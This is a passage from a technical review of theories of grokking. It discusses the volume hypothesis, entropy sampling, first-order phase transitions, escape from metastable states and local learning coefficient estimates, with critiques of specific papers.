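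*Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023) tests gradient-free methods, including *guess-and-check*, which is rejection sampling with a flat prior over the weights. Chiang and colleagues report that these methods reach test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there are few training examples, which is when such searches are feasible. Their explanation is the *volume hypothesis*: among weights with low training error, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't.

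Later work disputes this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than SGD. They attributed the earlier parity to the choice of initialisation and to how the loss was normalised. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes using much more data, and in many of their models the typical low-loss network generalised at least as well as a carefully trained one.

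Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the conflict. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, so "volume" is the number of weight settings. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that get $A$ training images and $Q$ test images right. Checking all $2^{76{,}000}$ settings of even the smallest network is impossible, so they estimated $g$ with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*. It flips a few weights at a time and accepts a move from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$ with probability $\min(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using its current estimate of $g$. After each step it raises the estimate for the current combination. Moves to common combinations soon become less likely to be accepted, so the walk spreads to rare ones. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimate of $g$ is close to correct up to a constant factor. Some runs took more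 than three weeks.

Among networks that classify every training image correctly, $g$ peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a network sampled at random from this group would almost certainly have that accuracy. For the smallest network, the table compares this accuracy with the one reached by ordinary training.

| Data set | Training images | Sampled accuracy | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
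|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training over sampling generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. Most of the shrinking happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's advantage grows slightly in three of their six combinations of network and data set, though the spread between runs could explain these increases. Training beats sampling in every comparison, so their results don't show that the gap would close or reverse with more data.

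This design assumes a flat prior over $\pm1$ weights and zero temperature, since only perfect fits count. It is closest to a test of the first-fit claim. The results fit that claim poorly, but the mismatch is in the opposite direction from grokking. Gradient descent generalises better than a random fit on these images, while on a table of sums it starts by memorising. If gradient descent generally preferred solutions that generalise well, that could explain the image results but not the plateau in grokking.

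Pakman and colleagues also explain why guess-and-check can generalise. If one draw computes the target function with probability $p$, the search takes at most about $1/p$ draws on average. It therefore selects from roughly $1/p$ functions, so the data required grow in proportion to $\log(1/p)$. The toy posterior for addition worked the same way.

It is not settled how the volumes depend on a network's width and depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for models that multiply several matrices together, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, though, the wider network did better under sampling than the narrower one, and extra depth had mixed effects.

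### The volume of memorising and generalising weights

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured these volumes for a network that does grok. They trained Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, with modulus 67, on half of the 4,489 pairs. They define the *entropy* $S(\ln L, A)$ as the logarithm of the volume of weights with average training loss $L$ and held-out accuracy $A$. Because real-valued weights could take up infinite volume, they confined each layer's weights to a range a little wider than normal training reaches.

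The estimate of the entropy $S$ comes from a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm adapted to continuous weights. The network moves through weight space like a particle with momentum and random kicks, and the running estimate of $S$ pushes it away from combinations of loss and accuracy that it has visited often. For addition, this took 60 million updates, at about 100 GPU-hours per million.

Entropy alone does not fix a posterior. With a flat prior inside the bounds, $n$ training pairs and temperature $T$, the posterior density at a given loss and accuracy would be proportional to

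$$e^{\,S(\ln L,\,A)\,-\,nL/T}.$$

Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing $T$ by comparing accuracies at the same training loss. Their *equilibrium curve* gives the held-out accuracy with the highest entropy at each loss. For $x+y$ and $x^2+y$, the curve reaches high accuracy at low loss, so among weights that fit the training pairs closely, generalising ones take up more volume than memorising ones. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, accuracy on the curve stays poor even at low loss. Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained with AdamW (a variant of Adam with weight decay), failed to generalise on this polynomial, as Power and colleagues' networks had on the same polynomial modulo 97. This is good evidence that volume helps determine which tables a network can learn.

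AdamW does not follow the equilibrium curve on the tables it can learn. Its path on a plot of loss against accuracy is roughly L-shaped, because training loss falls while accuracy stays low, taking the network far below the curve, and accuracy rises only later. Under this flat prior, the first-fit claim is therefore false for these tasks, and grokking is a move from a rare kind of solution to a common one, as the long-run claim would predict. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found a similar gap in smaller networks, with much higher test accuracy at maximum entropy than after typical training, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to transformers. In Pakman and colleagues' table, by contrast, trained networks generalise better than sampled ones. Since more data only narrowed the trained networks' advantage, the tasks or the priors must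 account for some of the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues compare the plateau to glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal, and it then slowly shifts towards a more stable arrangement. They suggest that training similarly lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising state, where gradients are too small to move it far. They found no drop in entropy between the memorising and generalising states, and the equilibrium curve was continuous. They take this as evidence that no barrier separates the two states and that grokking is not a first-order phase transition such as freezing.

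The evidence against a barrier is weaker than it looks. The entropy map has two dimensions and the network has about 215,000. A large volume of weights with 50% accuracy may exist without any of it lying on an easy route from a particular memorising network. The map shows that intermediate states are plentiful, and it can't show whether they connect. (Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied a different architecture and task from the work whose barrier they reject.)

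The choice of prior matters here too. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies at large weights. With bounds of $\pm1$, nearly every point would have a norm (the square root of the summed squares) close to 268, and neither random initialisation nor weight decay favours weights like these. When Zhang and colleagues instead held the norm at 30, AdamW stayed just below the equilibrium curve and generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training pairs. On that shell, the first-fit claim nearly holds and grokking almost disappears.

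### Shaking a network that has memorised

If generalising weights are more common than memorising ones and the network is just stuck at a memorising solution, random motion at low loss should lead it to generalise. A researcher posting on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tried this on modular addition without weight decay, but no network grokked. Adding noise to each step, or rewarding the network for moving away from its starting weights, raised held-out accuracy somewhat, but the lasting gains over Adam without weight decay were at most about 5 percentage points. Rewarding large weights raised accuracy by up to 40 points, but the gain was unstable and the network ended up worse than it began.

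The same researcher tried *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the loss as a hilly landscape and simulates a particle rolling over it, with occasional random changes of speed. In the long run it samples the posterior at a chosen temperature, which the researcher set using the starting loss. It did not work from any starting point along the grokking curve. It also failed with regularisation at a low temperature, where it should have behaved like slow gradient descent, so its failure is weak evidence about where the posterior lies. The researcher thought the code was right and blamed the number of dimensions and a limited computing budget.

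Without regularisation, the experiment is also a flawed test of the long-run claim, because the sampler has no equilibrium to approach. Scaling up the last layer keeps lowering the loss, so the volume of near-perfect fits is infinite under an unbounded flat prior. Zhang and colleagues' bounds, or a Gaussian prior, would solve this.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with WanD, an optimiser built from their sampling method. WanD uses momentum, noise and a running estimate of entropy that depends only on training loss. On addition, a network trained with WanD and no weight decay generalised after about 2,000 steps with almost no plateau, while its weight norm grew to about 175. AdamW also took about 2,000 steps to generalise, so on this task WanD must have removed the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalising mainly by fitting them later. On $x^2+y$, a mixture of WanD and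 AdamW generalised nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but the researchers set the proportions of the mixture using held-out accuracy, which is not available to an ordinary optimiser.

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tracked how far a network's weights moved while it trained on $x^2+y$ modulo 67. The distance a layer's weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. They also copied a network at different points in training, disturbed each copy slightly, and trained the copies separately. Copies made at the start drifted apart, but copies made at epoch 100 or 1,000 stayed nearly identical for a long time. They compare this to the ageing of glass, which responds less to disturbance the longer it has settled.

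During the plateau, the path through weight space was almost straight. This is weaker evidence than it seems against Shah's picture of a network wandering until it finds the rule by chance, because these runs used the whole training set in every step. They therefore had no batch noise, and their paths would have been straight without the small disturbance. The paths became more winding only after the network had generalised, so random exploration doesn't appear to have caused the jump in undisturbed training.

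When the path became nearly straight, Chan and colleagues swapped randomly chosen weights within the same layer. Swapping about 1% of the weights worked best and substantially shortened the delay. Large Gaussian noise had a similar effect. A swap rearranges the values in a layer without changing them, so the swap itself can't shorten the delay by shrinking the weights. These results are better evidence that slow motion causes the plateau than the measurements of motion alone, and they weaken the Alignment Forum result as a case against noise.

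The swaps don't sample a posterior, however. An exact sampler would accept or reject each swap according to how much it changes the probability of the weights. Chan and colleagues rejected a swap only if it raised the loss above its value at the start of training. Between swaps, the optimiser keeps lowering the loss as usual. No one knows which prior or temperature would match the long-run distribution of this process, so faster generalisation shows that disturbing the weights helps, but not what the network would converge to.

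### Same answers, different weights

A network that generalises perfectly may still have weights that are far from equilibrium. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks for addition modulo 67, one trained with AdamW and one obtained by entropy sampling. Both had a weight norm of 30 and answered every held-out pair correctly. The researchers then trained each network on the original training pairs plus 500 new examples with random inputs and labels. By the time the networks had memorised the new examples, accuracy on the original held-out pairs had fallen to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples followed addition modulo 37 instead, the accuracies were about 97% and 100%.

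The two networks also differed considerably inside. The *effective rank* of a weight matrix is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. For the matrix that computes attention queries, which help decide which inputs the network draws on, the effective rank was 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one. The researchers interpret the higher figure as a richer representation that protects what the network has learned. But a 128-by-128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103, so a simpler possibility is that the sampled network's matrix is mostly random numbers that have no effect on the sums.

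The comparison uses one starting network of each kind, and the sampled one had a higher training loss, about 0.37 against 0.14. Holding the norm at 30 also removes most of the delay, so the AdamW network had not grokked in the usual sense. It had trained for only 120 epochs, and longer training might have brought it closer to the sampled one. But the sampling claim is about functions, and both networks compute the same function on the whole table, even though one of them is far from a typical draw from the posterior over weights.

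## Theories of grokking as a change of equilibrium or an escape from a metastable state

Nobody knows the long-run distribution of SGD or AdamW, so when a network trained with either one disagrees with a posterior, it is hard to tell whether the method samples from a different distribution or just needs more time. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, avoided this problem by training with Langevin dynamics and weight decay. With squared error loss, the long-run distribution of this process is the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior on the weights and Gaussian label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Training therefore samples from a posterior in the long run by construction, and the remaining question is whether such a posterior can produce anything that looks like grokking.

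### A posterior that changes abruptly

In their first model, a fixed function (the teacher) supplies the labels and a network (the student) learns them. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the teacher looks at it along a single direction $w_*$ of length 1:

$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z), \qquad z = w_*\cdot x .$$

The student has $N$ hidden neurons. Each neuron applies an S-shaped function to its own weighted sum of the inputs, $w\cdot x$, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts both sets of weights.

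Rubin and colleagues summarise each neuron by its overlap with the teacher, $\Phi = w\cdot w_*$. This is their *order parameter*, a single number that shows which state a system is in. A neuron with $\Phi$ near 0 ignores the teacher's direction, and one with $\Phi$ near $1$ or $-1$ has aligned with it. In a suitable limit of large networks, the neurons become independent draws from one distribution, in which the probability of an overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,\hat S(\Phi)}$, with

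$$\hat S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{q}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{q}\right)^2, \qquad q = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2 .$$

The first term is the cost of a large overlap under the prior, where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the typical size of the input weights. The second is the benefit of reducing the network's remaining error, where $b$ and $c$ measure how much of the linear and cubic parts of the teacher the network still gets wrong. The benefit scales with

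$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights under the prior. More data, less noise or a narrower network all raise $u$. Data and noise enter only through $n/\sigma^2$, so doubling the data has the same effect as halving the noise variance.

Small differences in $\hat S$ have a large effect on probability because $d$ multiplies them. With $d=150$, an overlap whose $\hat S$ is lower by 0.1 is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as likely. While $u$ is small, $\hat S$ is lowest at $\Phi=0$ and nearly every neuron stays near there. For $\epsilon=-0.3$, two other minima near $\Phi=\pm1$ become equally low at $u\approx 30.2$. Physicists call such a change *first-order*, meaning that the preferred state jumps to a separate minimum instead of shifting gradually.

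The theory has three phases. In the first, below the critical value, the overlaps form a bell curve around zero. In the second, only some neurons have aligned with the teacher. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixture to vapour under compression, where droplets form and relieve the pressure, so the remaining vapour does not condense. Similarly, each aligned neuron reduces the error that favoured alignment, so the minima stay equally deep over a range of $u$. In the third phase, the aligned minima are deeper and almost all neurons specialise.

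### How well the theory fits trained networks

Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks for 360,000 epochs. Their basic setting was $N=700$, $n=3000$, $d=150$ and $\sigma_a^2=8/700$, for which $u$ reaches 30.2 at a noise variance of $\sigma^2=0.18$. The cubic part of the trained networks' output began to approach the teacher's value at about this noise level, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the network and data together. The overlaps of individual neurons also followed the predicted distribution, including a group that appeared near 1. The match was worst close to the transition, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the networks. They list noise levels 0.05 apart, so the experiment can only place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20.

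Rubin and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, but these finite networks began to learn it with 3,000. A finite network's posterior can favour a rule that the Gaussian process would miss, which matters for the comparisons that used a Gaussian process in place of the posterior.

Their second model is addition modulo a prime $P$. The order parameter is how strongly a neuron uses one frequency. Below the transition, $(P-1)^2$ patterns in the addition table are equally likely under the posterior, so learning requires about as many examples as the table has cells. Above it, neurons pick up the waves of the generalising algorithm. For $P=401$ and 1,000 neurons, numerical solutions of the theory's equations give a mixed phase from $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ down to $0.175$, over which the error falls by 30%. Rubin and colleagues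 trained no networks on this task, but cite earlier experiments that found the same waves. They also added an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to make the equations solvable, though they report similar results with a more natural version.

### No clock and no gap

Each of these phases is an equilibrium for fixed values of $n$, $\sigma^2$ and $N$. These values don't change during an ordinary run, so the run has only one equilibrium and can't move from one equilibrium phase to another. The toy posterior for addition had the same limitation.

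The theory also leaves out the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. To make the equations manageable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which makes training and test error equal. In the modular model, the training set is the whole table, so no cells are held out for testing.

An appendix partly fills these gaps. Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths for seven million epochs, on only 600 examples and with $\epsilon=-1.2$. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 took the networks through the transition. At width 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. These runs are the best evidence so far that a process with a known Bayesian equilibrium can show delayed generalisation. But the width stayed at 700 throughout training, so the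 change of equilibrium with width can't explain why the drop came late.

The equation for $u$ suggests one way time could matter. If the noise variance fell from 0.25 to 0.15 during a run in the basic setting, $u$ would rise from 15.7 to 43.5 and cross the critical value, as it would if the network received more data. This would be a concrete mechanism for the time-as-data claim, but Rubin and colleagues kept the noise fixed within each run, so their experiments don't test it.

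### Whether ordinary grokking involves a sharp transition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a phase transition in transformers trained with AdamW on modular addition. True phase transitions exist only in infinitely large systems. In finite systems they are blurred but sharpen as the system grows, whereas a gradual change stays blurred. They treated the modulus as the system's size, varied the share of the addition table used for training, and measured how strongly the trained network's internal activity was concentrated in five directions.

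As the modulus increased from 53 to 397, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper and settled at around 39–42% of the table. The variation between runs also kept growing, which favours a phase transition over a gradual change. It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order. One statistic turned negative at the two largest moduli, as it might at a first-order transition, but the 50 runs at each setting formed one cluster, whereas two coexisting phases would have produced two.

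That single cluster is weak evidence against Rubin and colleagues' account, because their mixed phase is a mixture of neurons within one network. If every network has hundreds of neurons and the same expected share of aligned ones, the networks should all look alike.

The location of the boundary is also hard to interpret, because training stopped after at most 40,000 steps. The delay before generalisation grows steeply as the training set shrinks, so some networks below the boundary might have generalised with more training. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised after training on 30% of the table.

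### Waiting behind a barrier

Physics has a standard explanation for why some systems take a long time to reach equilibrium, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) illustrates with a vapour that would have lower free energy as a liquid. A droplet's surface raises the free energy and its bulk lowers it. The surface effect dominates in small droplets, so they shrink, and only a droplet that reaches a critical size by chance will grow. Until one does, the vapour is in a *metastable state*, which is stable against small disturbances even though another state has lower free energy.

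For a process with noise at temperature $T$, the average wait is roughly

$$\tau \approx \tau_0\,e^{\Delta F/T},$$

where $\tau_0$ is the time scale of small fluctuations and $\Delta F$ is the height of the barrier, measured from the free energy of the starting state. (Free energy here has the same units as the cost, so a region's probability is proportional to $e^{-F/T}$, which matches the earlier definition at $T=1$.) Raising $\Delta F/T$ from 5 to 10 lengthens the wait by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, from about 148 to about 22,000 times $\tau_0$. Modest differences between tasks or settings could therefore produce very different delays.

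Suppose $T=1$ and the free energy is 0 in the memorising state, 10 at the top of the barrier, and $-20$ in the generalising state. The process leaves the memorising state after about 22,000 units of time. To return, it would have to climb a barrier of 30, which takes about $10^{13}$ units. An observer would see a long plateau, one switch and no return, even though the process samples its posterior correctly in the long run. The dilemma about rejection sampling therefore doesn't rule out a sampler that moves between states.

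The account doesn't explain how the network gets into the memorising state. In the example, the generalising state has about 485 million times the posterior mass of the memorising one, and Mingard and colleagues argued that large differences in volume should steer training towards the larger region from the start. A physical system is usually in a metastable state because it settled there when that state was the preferred one and conditions later changed, but a network that starts from random weights has no such history.

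### A trap built on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately gave a network that history. The network multiplies its input by three matrices in turn, with no non-linearity between them, so it can only compute linear functions. It can't memorise its noisy training data, and they conclude that grokking doesn't need a memorising solution.

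The data contain two patterns, or features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If the network has learned a feature of strength $s$ to a degree $\lambda$, the loss from that feature with weight decay $\beta$ is

$$\tfrac12(\lambda - s)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,\lambda^{2/3}.$$

Near $\lambda=0$, the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls. For a network that has not learned a feature, the sum of the two therefore has to increase before learning the feature can reduce it.

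At $\beta=0.32$, randomly initialized networks learned both features in about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner then trained a network with slightly stronger weight decay, which removed the weaker feature, and returned $\beta$ to 0.32. The network kept only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then suddenly learned the second. A network that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, pausing at one feature along the way. A metastable state can therefore cause a long delay followed by abrupt learning, but in these experiments the delay appeared only after the researchers put the network in that state.

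If batch noise drives the escape, its effective temperature should be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and the logarithm of the wait before escape should be linear in the inverse of that ratio. Ersoy and Wiesner tried five learning rates with the batch size fixed, and a straight line fit their results with $R^2=0.991$ (1 is a perfect fit). But a lower learning rate slows down all of training. If there were no barrier and the wait were inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five rates would still give an $R^2$ of about 0.91.

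The barrier height is a bigger problem. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, while Ersoy and Wiesner compute 0.003 for the easiest path. (Solving the formula above for these settings gives about 0.03.) They attribute the difference to entropy in the network's 170 dimensions. But in their equation the entropy term is proportional to the temperature, and the exponent divides it by the temperature, so entropy multiplies every waiting time by the same factor and doesn't change the slope.

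The direction of the escape is also doubtful. By the formula, the states with and without the weaker feature have equal loss at $\beta=(s/2)^{4/3}\approx0.295$. At $\beta=0.32$, the state with both features has the higher loss, so the network would have escaped to a less stable state unless entropy offset the difference in loss.

Ersoy and Wiesner did reproduce the usual gap between training and test error in another experiment, in which they trained a trapped network on only 25 examples at $\beta=0.0025$. Both errors stayed on a plateau for about 1,500 epochs, with the test error higher, and then fell. But with so little weight decay, the formula gives a barrier of only about $10^{-8}$. There was also no batch noise unless the batches repeated examples, because the batch size of 64 exceeded the size of the training set. The plateau more likely came from slow growth from very small weights.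 If all three matrices contain almost nothing of a feature, the gradient for each is the product of two tiny numbers.

### A test of the escape rate on modular addition

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a similar exponential law on networks that do memorise. The hypothesis was that the time from memorising to generalising grows exponentially with the drop in free energy between the two states. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The free energies were calculated from each network's loss and an estimate of its learning coefficient.

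The logarithm of the delay tended consistently downward as the free-energy difference increased, which Lakkapragada counts as agreement with the hypothesis. The fit was poor, with a low $R^2$. The direction the hypothesis predicts is also unclear, because Lakkapragada defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one but then calls it negative, which would mean free energy rises during grokking.

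A second experiment used 60 very small networks that pass through several arrangements of their weights as they train. The trend in these networks was upward, but it reversed when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to detect the transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

The poor fit is weak evidence against metastability because the test leaves out the height of the barrier. In the example with free energies of 0, 10 and $-20$, moving the generalising state to $-40$ would double the drop but leave the wait at 22,000, because the wait depends only on the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists how to estimate that height as an open problem. Excluding the 332 of 500 networks that hadn't grokked by the end of training could also distort the trend.

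### Drift without a barrier

A network could also take a long time to generalise without having to climb a loss barrier. A network with many more weights than training examples may have a large connected set of weight settings that all fit the training data perfectly. The loss gradient is zero everywhere in this set, so once the network reaches it, the weights wander under noise alone. If most of the set generalises, as Zhang and colleagues' volume estimates suggest for some tables, the network will probably end up with weights that generalise.

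Volume alone could also explain why the network then stays among the generalising settings. If memorising settings made up a millionth of all the settings that fit the training data, a network that wandered evenly over them all would spend a millionth of its time memorising. Batch noise may add to this effect, because it tends to move networks from narrow valleys into flat ones, which have more volume.

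Some models in physics change very slowly even without energy barriers. In *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers*, particles move among states, and the energy falls whenever a state becomes empty. The system has no metastable states, but it still slows down drastically as it approaches the minimum energy. The particles collect in fewer states, so more of them have to leave a state to empty it and lower the energy again.

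Changing the noise would help to distinguish a barrier from drift. Suppose the wait is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ units because an energy barrier has a height of $10T$. Halving the temperature would raise the exponent to 20 and the wait to about 485 million units. A random walk over level ground slows only in proportion to the temperature, so its wait would double. With SGD, the cleanest way to change the noise is to change the batch size and keep the learning rate fixed, which avoids the problem with Ersoy and Wiesner's test.

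The spread of waiting times would also help distinguish escape through a rare event from steady progress. If escape depends on one rare event, the chance of escaping in the next epoch is the same however long the network has already waited. If many copies of one memorising network were trained with different random batches and waited 10,000 epochs on average, about one in ten should generalise within the first 1,000 epochs, and one in twenty should still be memorising after 30,000. Steady progress through many small steps would produce waits much closer to the average.

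Existing results suggest that neither kind of random motion explains most of the delay in modular arithmetic. Chan and colleagues' networks generalised without batch noise. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the generalising circuit was already forming early in the plateau. If there was a barrier, the network had probably crossed it by then, and the circuit then grew slowly for most of the plateau, like a droplet past its critical size. Weight decay was acting throughout that time and can move a network steadily without noise.

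### What a long delay implies for the long-run claim

A long delay before generalisation is compatible with the long-run claim. Rubin and colleagues' networks with 600 examples generalised late under a process known to approach a posterior, and the theory of Langevin dynamics sets no limit on how long that approach may take.

However, anyone free to choose the barrier can fit almost any delay, because waits of 10,000 and 1,000,000 steps differ by only 4.6 in $\Delta F/T$. The length of the plateau is therefore weak evidence about whether training with SGD or AdamW approaches a posterior.

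A better test would start some networks from a memorising solution and others from a generalising one, then train both groups with the same data, noise and weight decay. If the process has reached equilibrium, the two groups should end up with the same mix of solutions. Networks staying at the generalising solution would not be enough to show equilibrium, because that state could also be metastable. Ersoy and Wiesner's network that started with neither feature spent thousands of epochs in the one-feature state before it moved on, and anyone who stopped training during that time could have mistaken that state for the final one.

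## Local free energy and the learning coefficient measured during training

Comparing runs from different starting points may take too long to show which kind of solution has more posterior mass. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, offers a shortcut by relating a region's posterior mass to the shape of the loss around the best weights in that region. Researchers can probe that shape around a single trained network.

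### Volume around a solution

Let $w^*$ be the best weight setting in some region. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior mass of the settings in that region whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). If there is one weight $w$ and the excess loss is $w^2$, the values of $w$ within tolerance $\varepsilon$ run from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter then leaves a tenth of the volume, so $\lambda=1/2$. If the excess loss is $w^4$, it leaves about a third of the volume, and $\lambda=1/4$. Adding another weight raises $\lambda$ by $1/2$ if the weight has its own quadratic effect on the loss, and doesn't change $\lambda$ if it has no effect.

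In a classical statistical model, all $d$ weights have quadratic effects, so $\lambda=d/2$. In a neural network, many changes to the weights don't change the function, which makes the model *singular* and usually puts $\lambda$ below $d/2$. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective number of weights.

The free energy follows from this volume. With $n$ training examples, an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the likelihood by $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so most of the posterior mass comes from settings with an excess loss up to about $1/n$. These have a prior mass of about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm is $\lambda\ln n$ plus a constant. The full expansion is

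$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + \text{constant},$$

where $m$, a whole number that is often 1, comes from the logarithmic factor ignored above. The prior density near $w^*$ affects only the constant. A Gaussian prior that favours small weights can therefore change a region's posterior mass without changing its LLC.

### Fit against volume

The table gives the first two terms of the free energy, $nL+\lambda\ln n$, for three invented regions. Lower values mean more posterior mass.

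| Region | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 0.1, $\lambda=10$ | 56 | 169 | 1,092 |
| Loss 0, $\lambda=20$ | 92 | 138 | 184 |
| Loss 0, $\lambda=30$ | 138 | 207 | 276 |

The region with the worst fit has the lowest free energy at $n=100$ because it has the smallest $\lambda$. Above about 1,457 examples, its free energy is higher than that of the region with $\lambda=30$, since $n$ grows much faster than $\ln n$. These two terms can't produce the opposite switch, in which a region with a worse fit and a smaller $\lambda$ has higher free energy at small $n$ and lower free energy at large $n$. When two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ has lower free energy at every sample size.

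In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training set. If the generalising one has the smaller LLC, these terms favour it at any number of examples, so they can't explain why a posterior would prefer memorising when data are scarce. The toy posterior for addition did have a critical number of training pairs, because each new pair ruled out most of the remaining memorising tables. A memorising network would also get most newly added pairs wrong. The expansion holds the setting $w^*$ fixed as $n$ grows, but no single memorising setting keeps fitting a growing training set.

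### Estimating the coefficient by local sampling

Nobody can measure $V(\varepsilon)$ directly in a space with 100,000 dimensions. The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues proposed, starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes random steps nearby using a form of Langevin dynamics. The steps sample from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

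Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and the term with $\gamma$ acts as a spring that keeps the sampler near its starting point. The estimate is the average rise in training loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Without the spring, a weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds exactly 1/2 to this average, however steep the effect is. A weight with a fourth-power effect adds 1/4, and one with no effect adds nothing. Each weight adds the same amount to $\lambda$.

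The spring breaks this equality. If the excess loss from one weight is $\tfrac12hw^2$, the weight adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=5$. At these settings, a weight with curvature $h=10$ adds 0.49, but one with $h=0.01$ adds only 0.03, although both add 1/2 to the true LLC. The estimate can therefore fall because the loss surface has become less steep, even if $\lambda$ has not changed.

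Cullen and colleagues also varied the spring strength and the sampler's step size for one trained network, and the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons between estimated and theoretical values are difficult, so they compared only estimates made with the same sampler settings. This is a reasonable way to follow one network over time, but steepness still affects the estimates.

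### The estimate rises and falls during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53, using one-hot inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons with quadratic activations. The networks trained with weight decay on 40% of the 2,809 pairs, for 100,000 epochs in the basic setting. The estimated local learning coefficient peaked and fell, closely following the loss on the held-out pairs. The basic setting used a single random seed, but the pattern was similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Cullen and colleagues note that Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar curves for modular addition in 2023.

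The sampler uses only training pairs, so the fall in the LLC is a sign of generalisation that can be measured without held-out data. The fall also suggests that the network moves to a region with more volume, as expected if grokking is slow convergence to a posterior. However, the LLC falls at about the same time as held-out performance improves, so it gives little advance warning.

Weight decay may explain part of the fall. In a network of this kind, the effect of changing one weight depends on the sizes of the others, so smaller weights tend to make the loss surface less steep, which lowers the estimate. In an informal rerun of an earlier LLC experiment on modular addition, the norm of the weights followed nearly the same curve as the LLC, and the person who ran it concluded that the two measured basically the same thing there. They don't always move together, since in a transformer trained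 to do linear regression from examples in its input, the estimated LLC fell during some stages while the norm rose. But for modular addition, until someone separates the effect of weight decay from other possible causes, a falling LLC is weak evidence of anything else.

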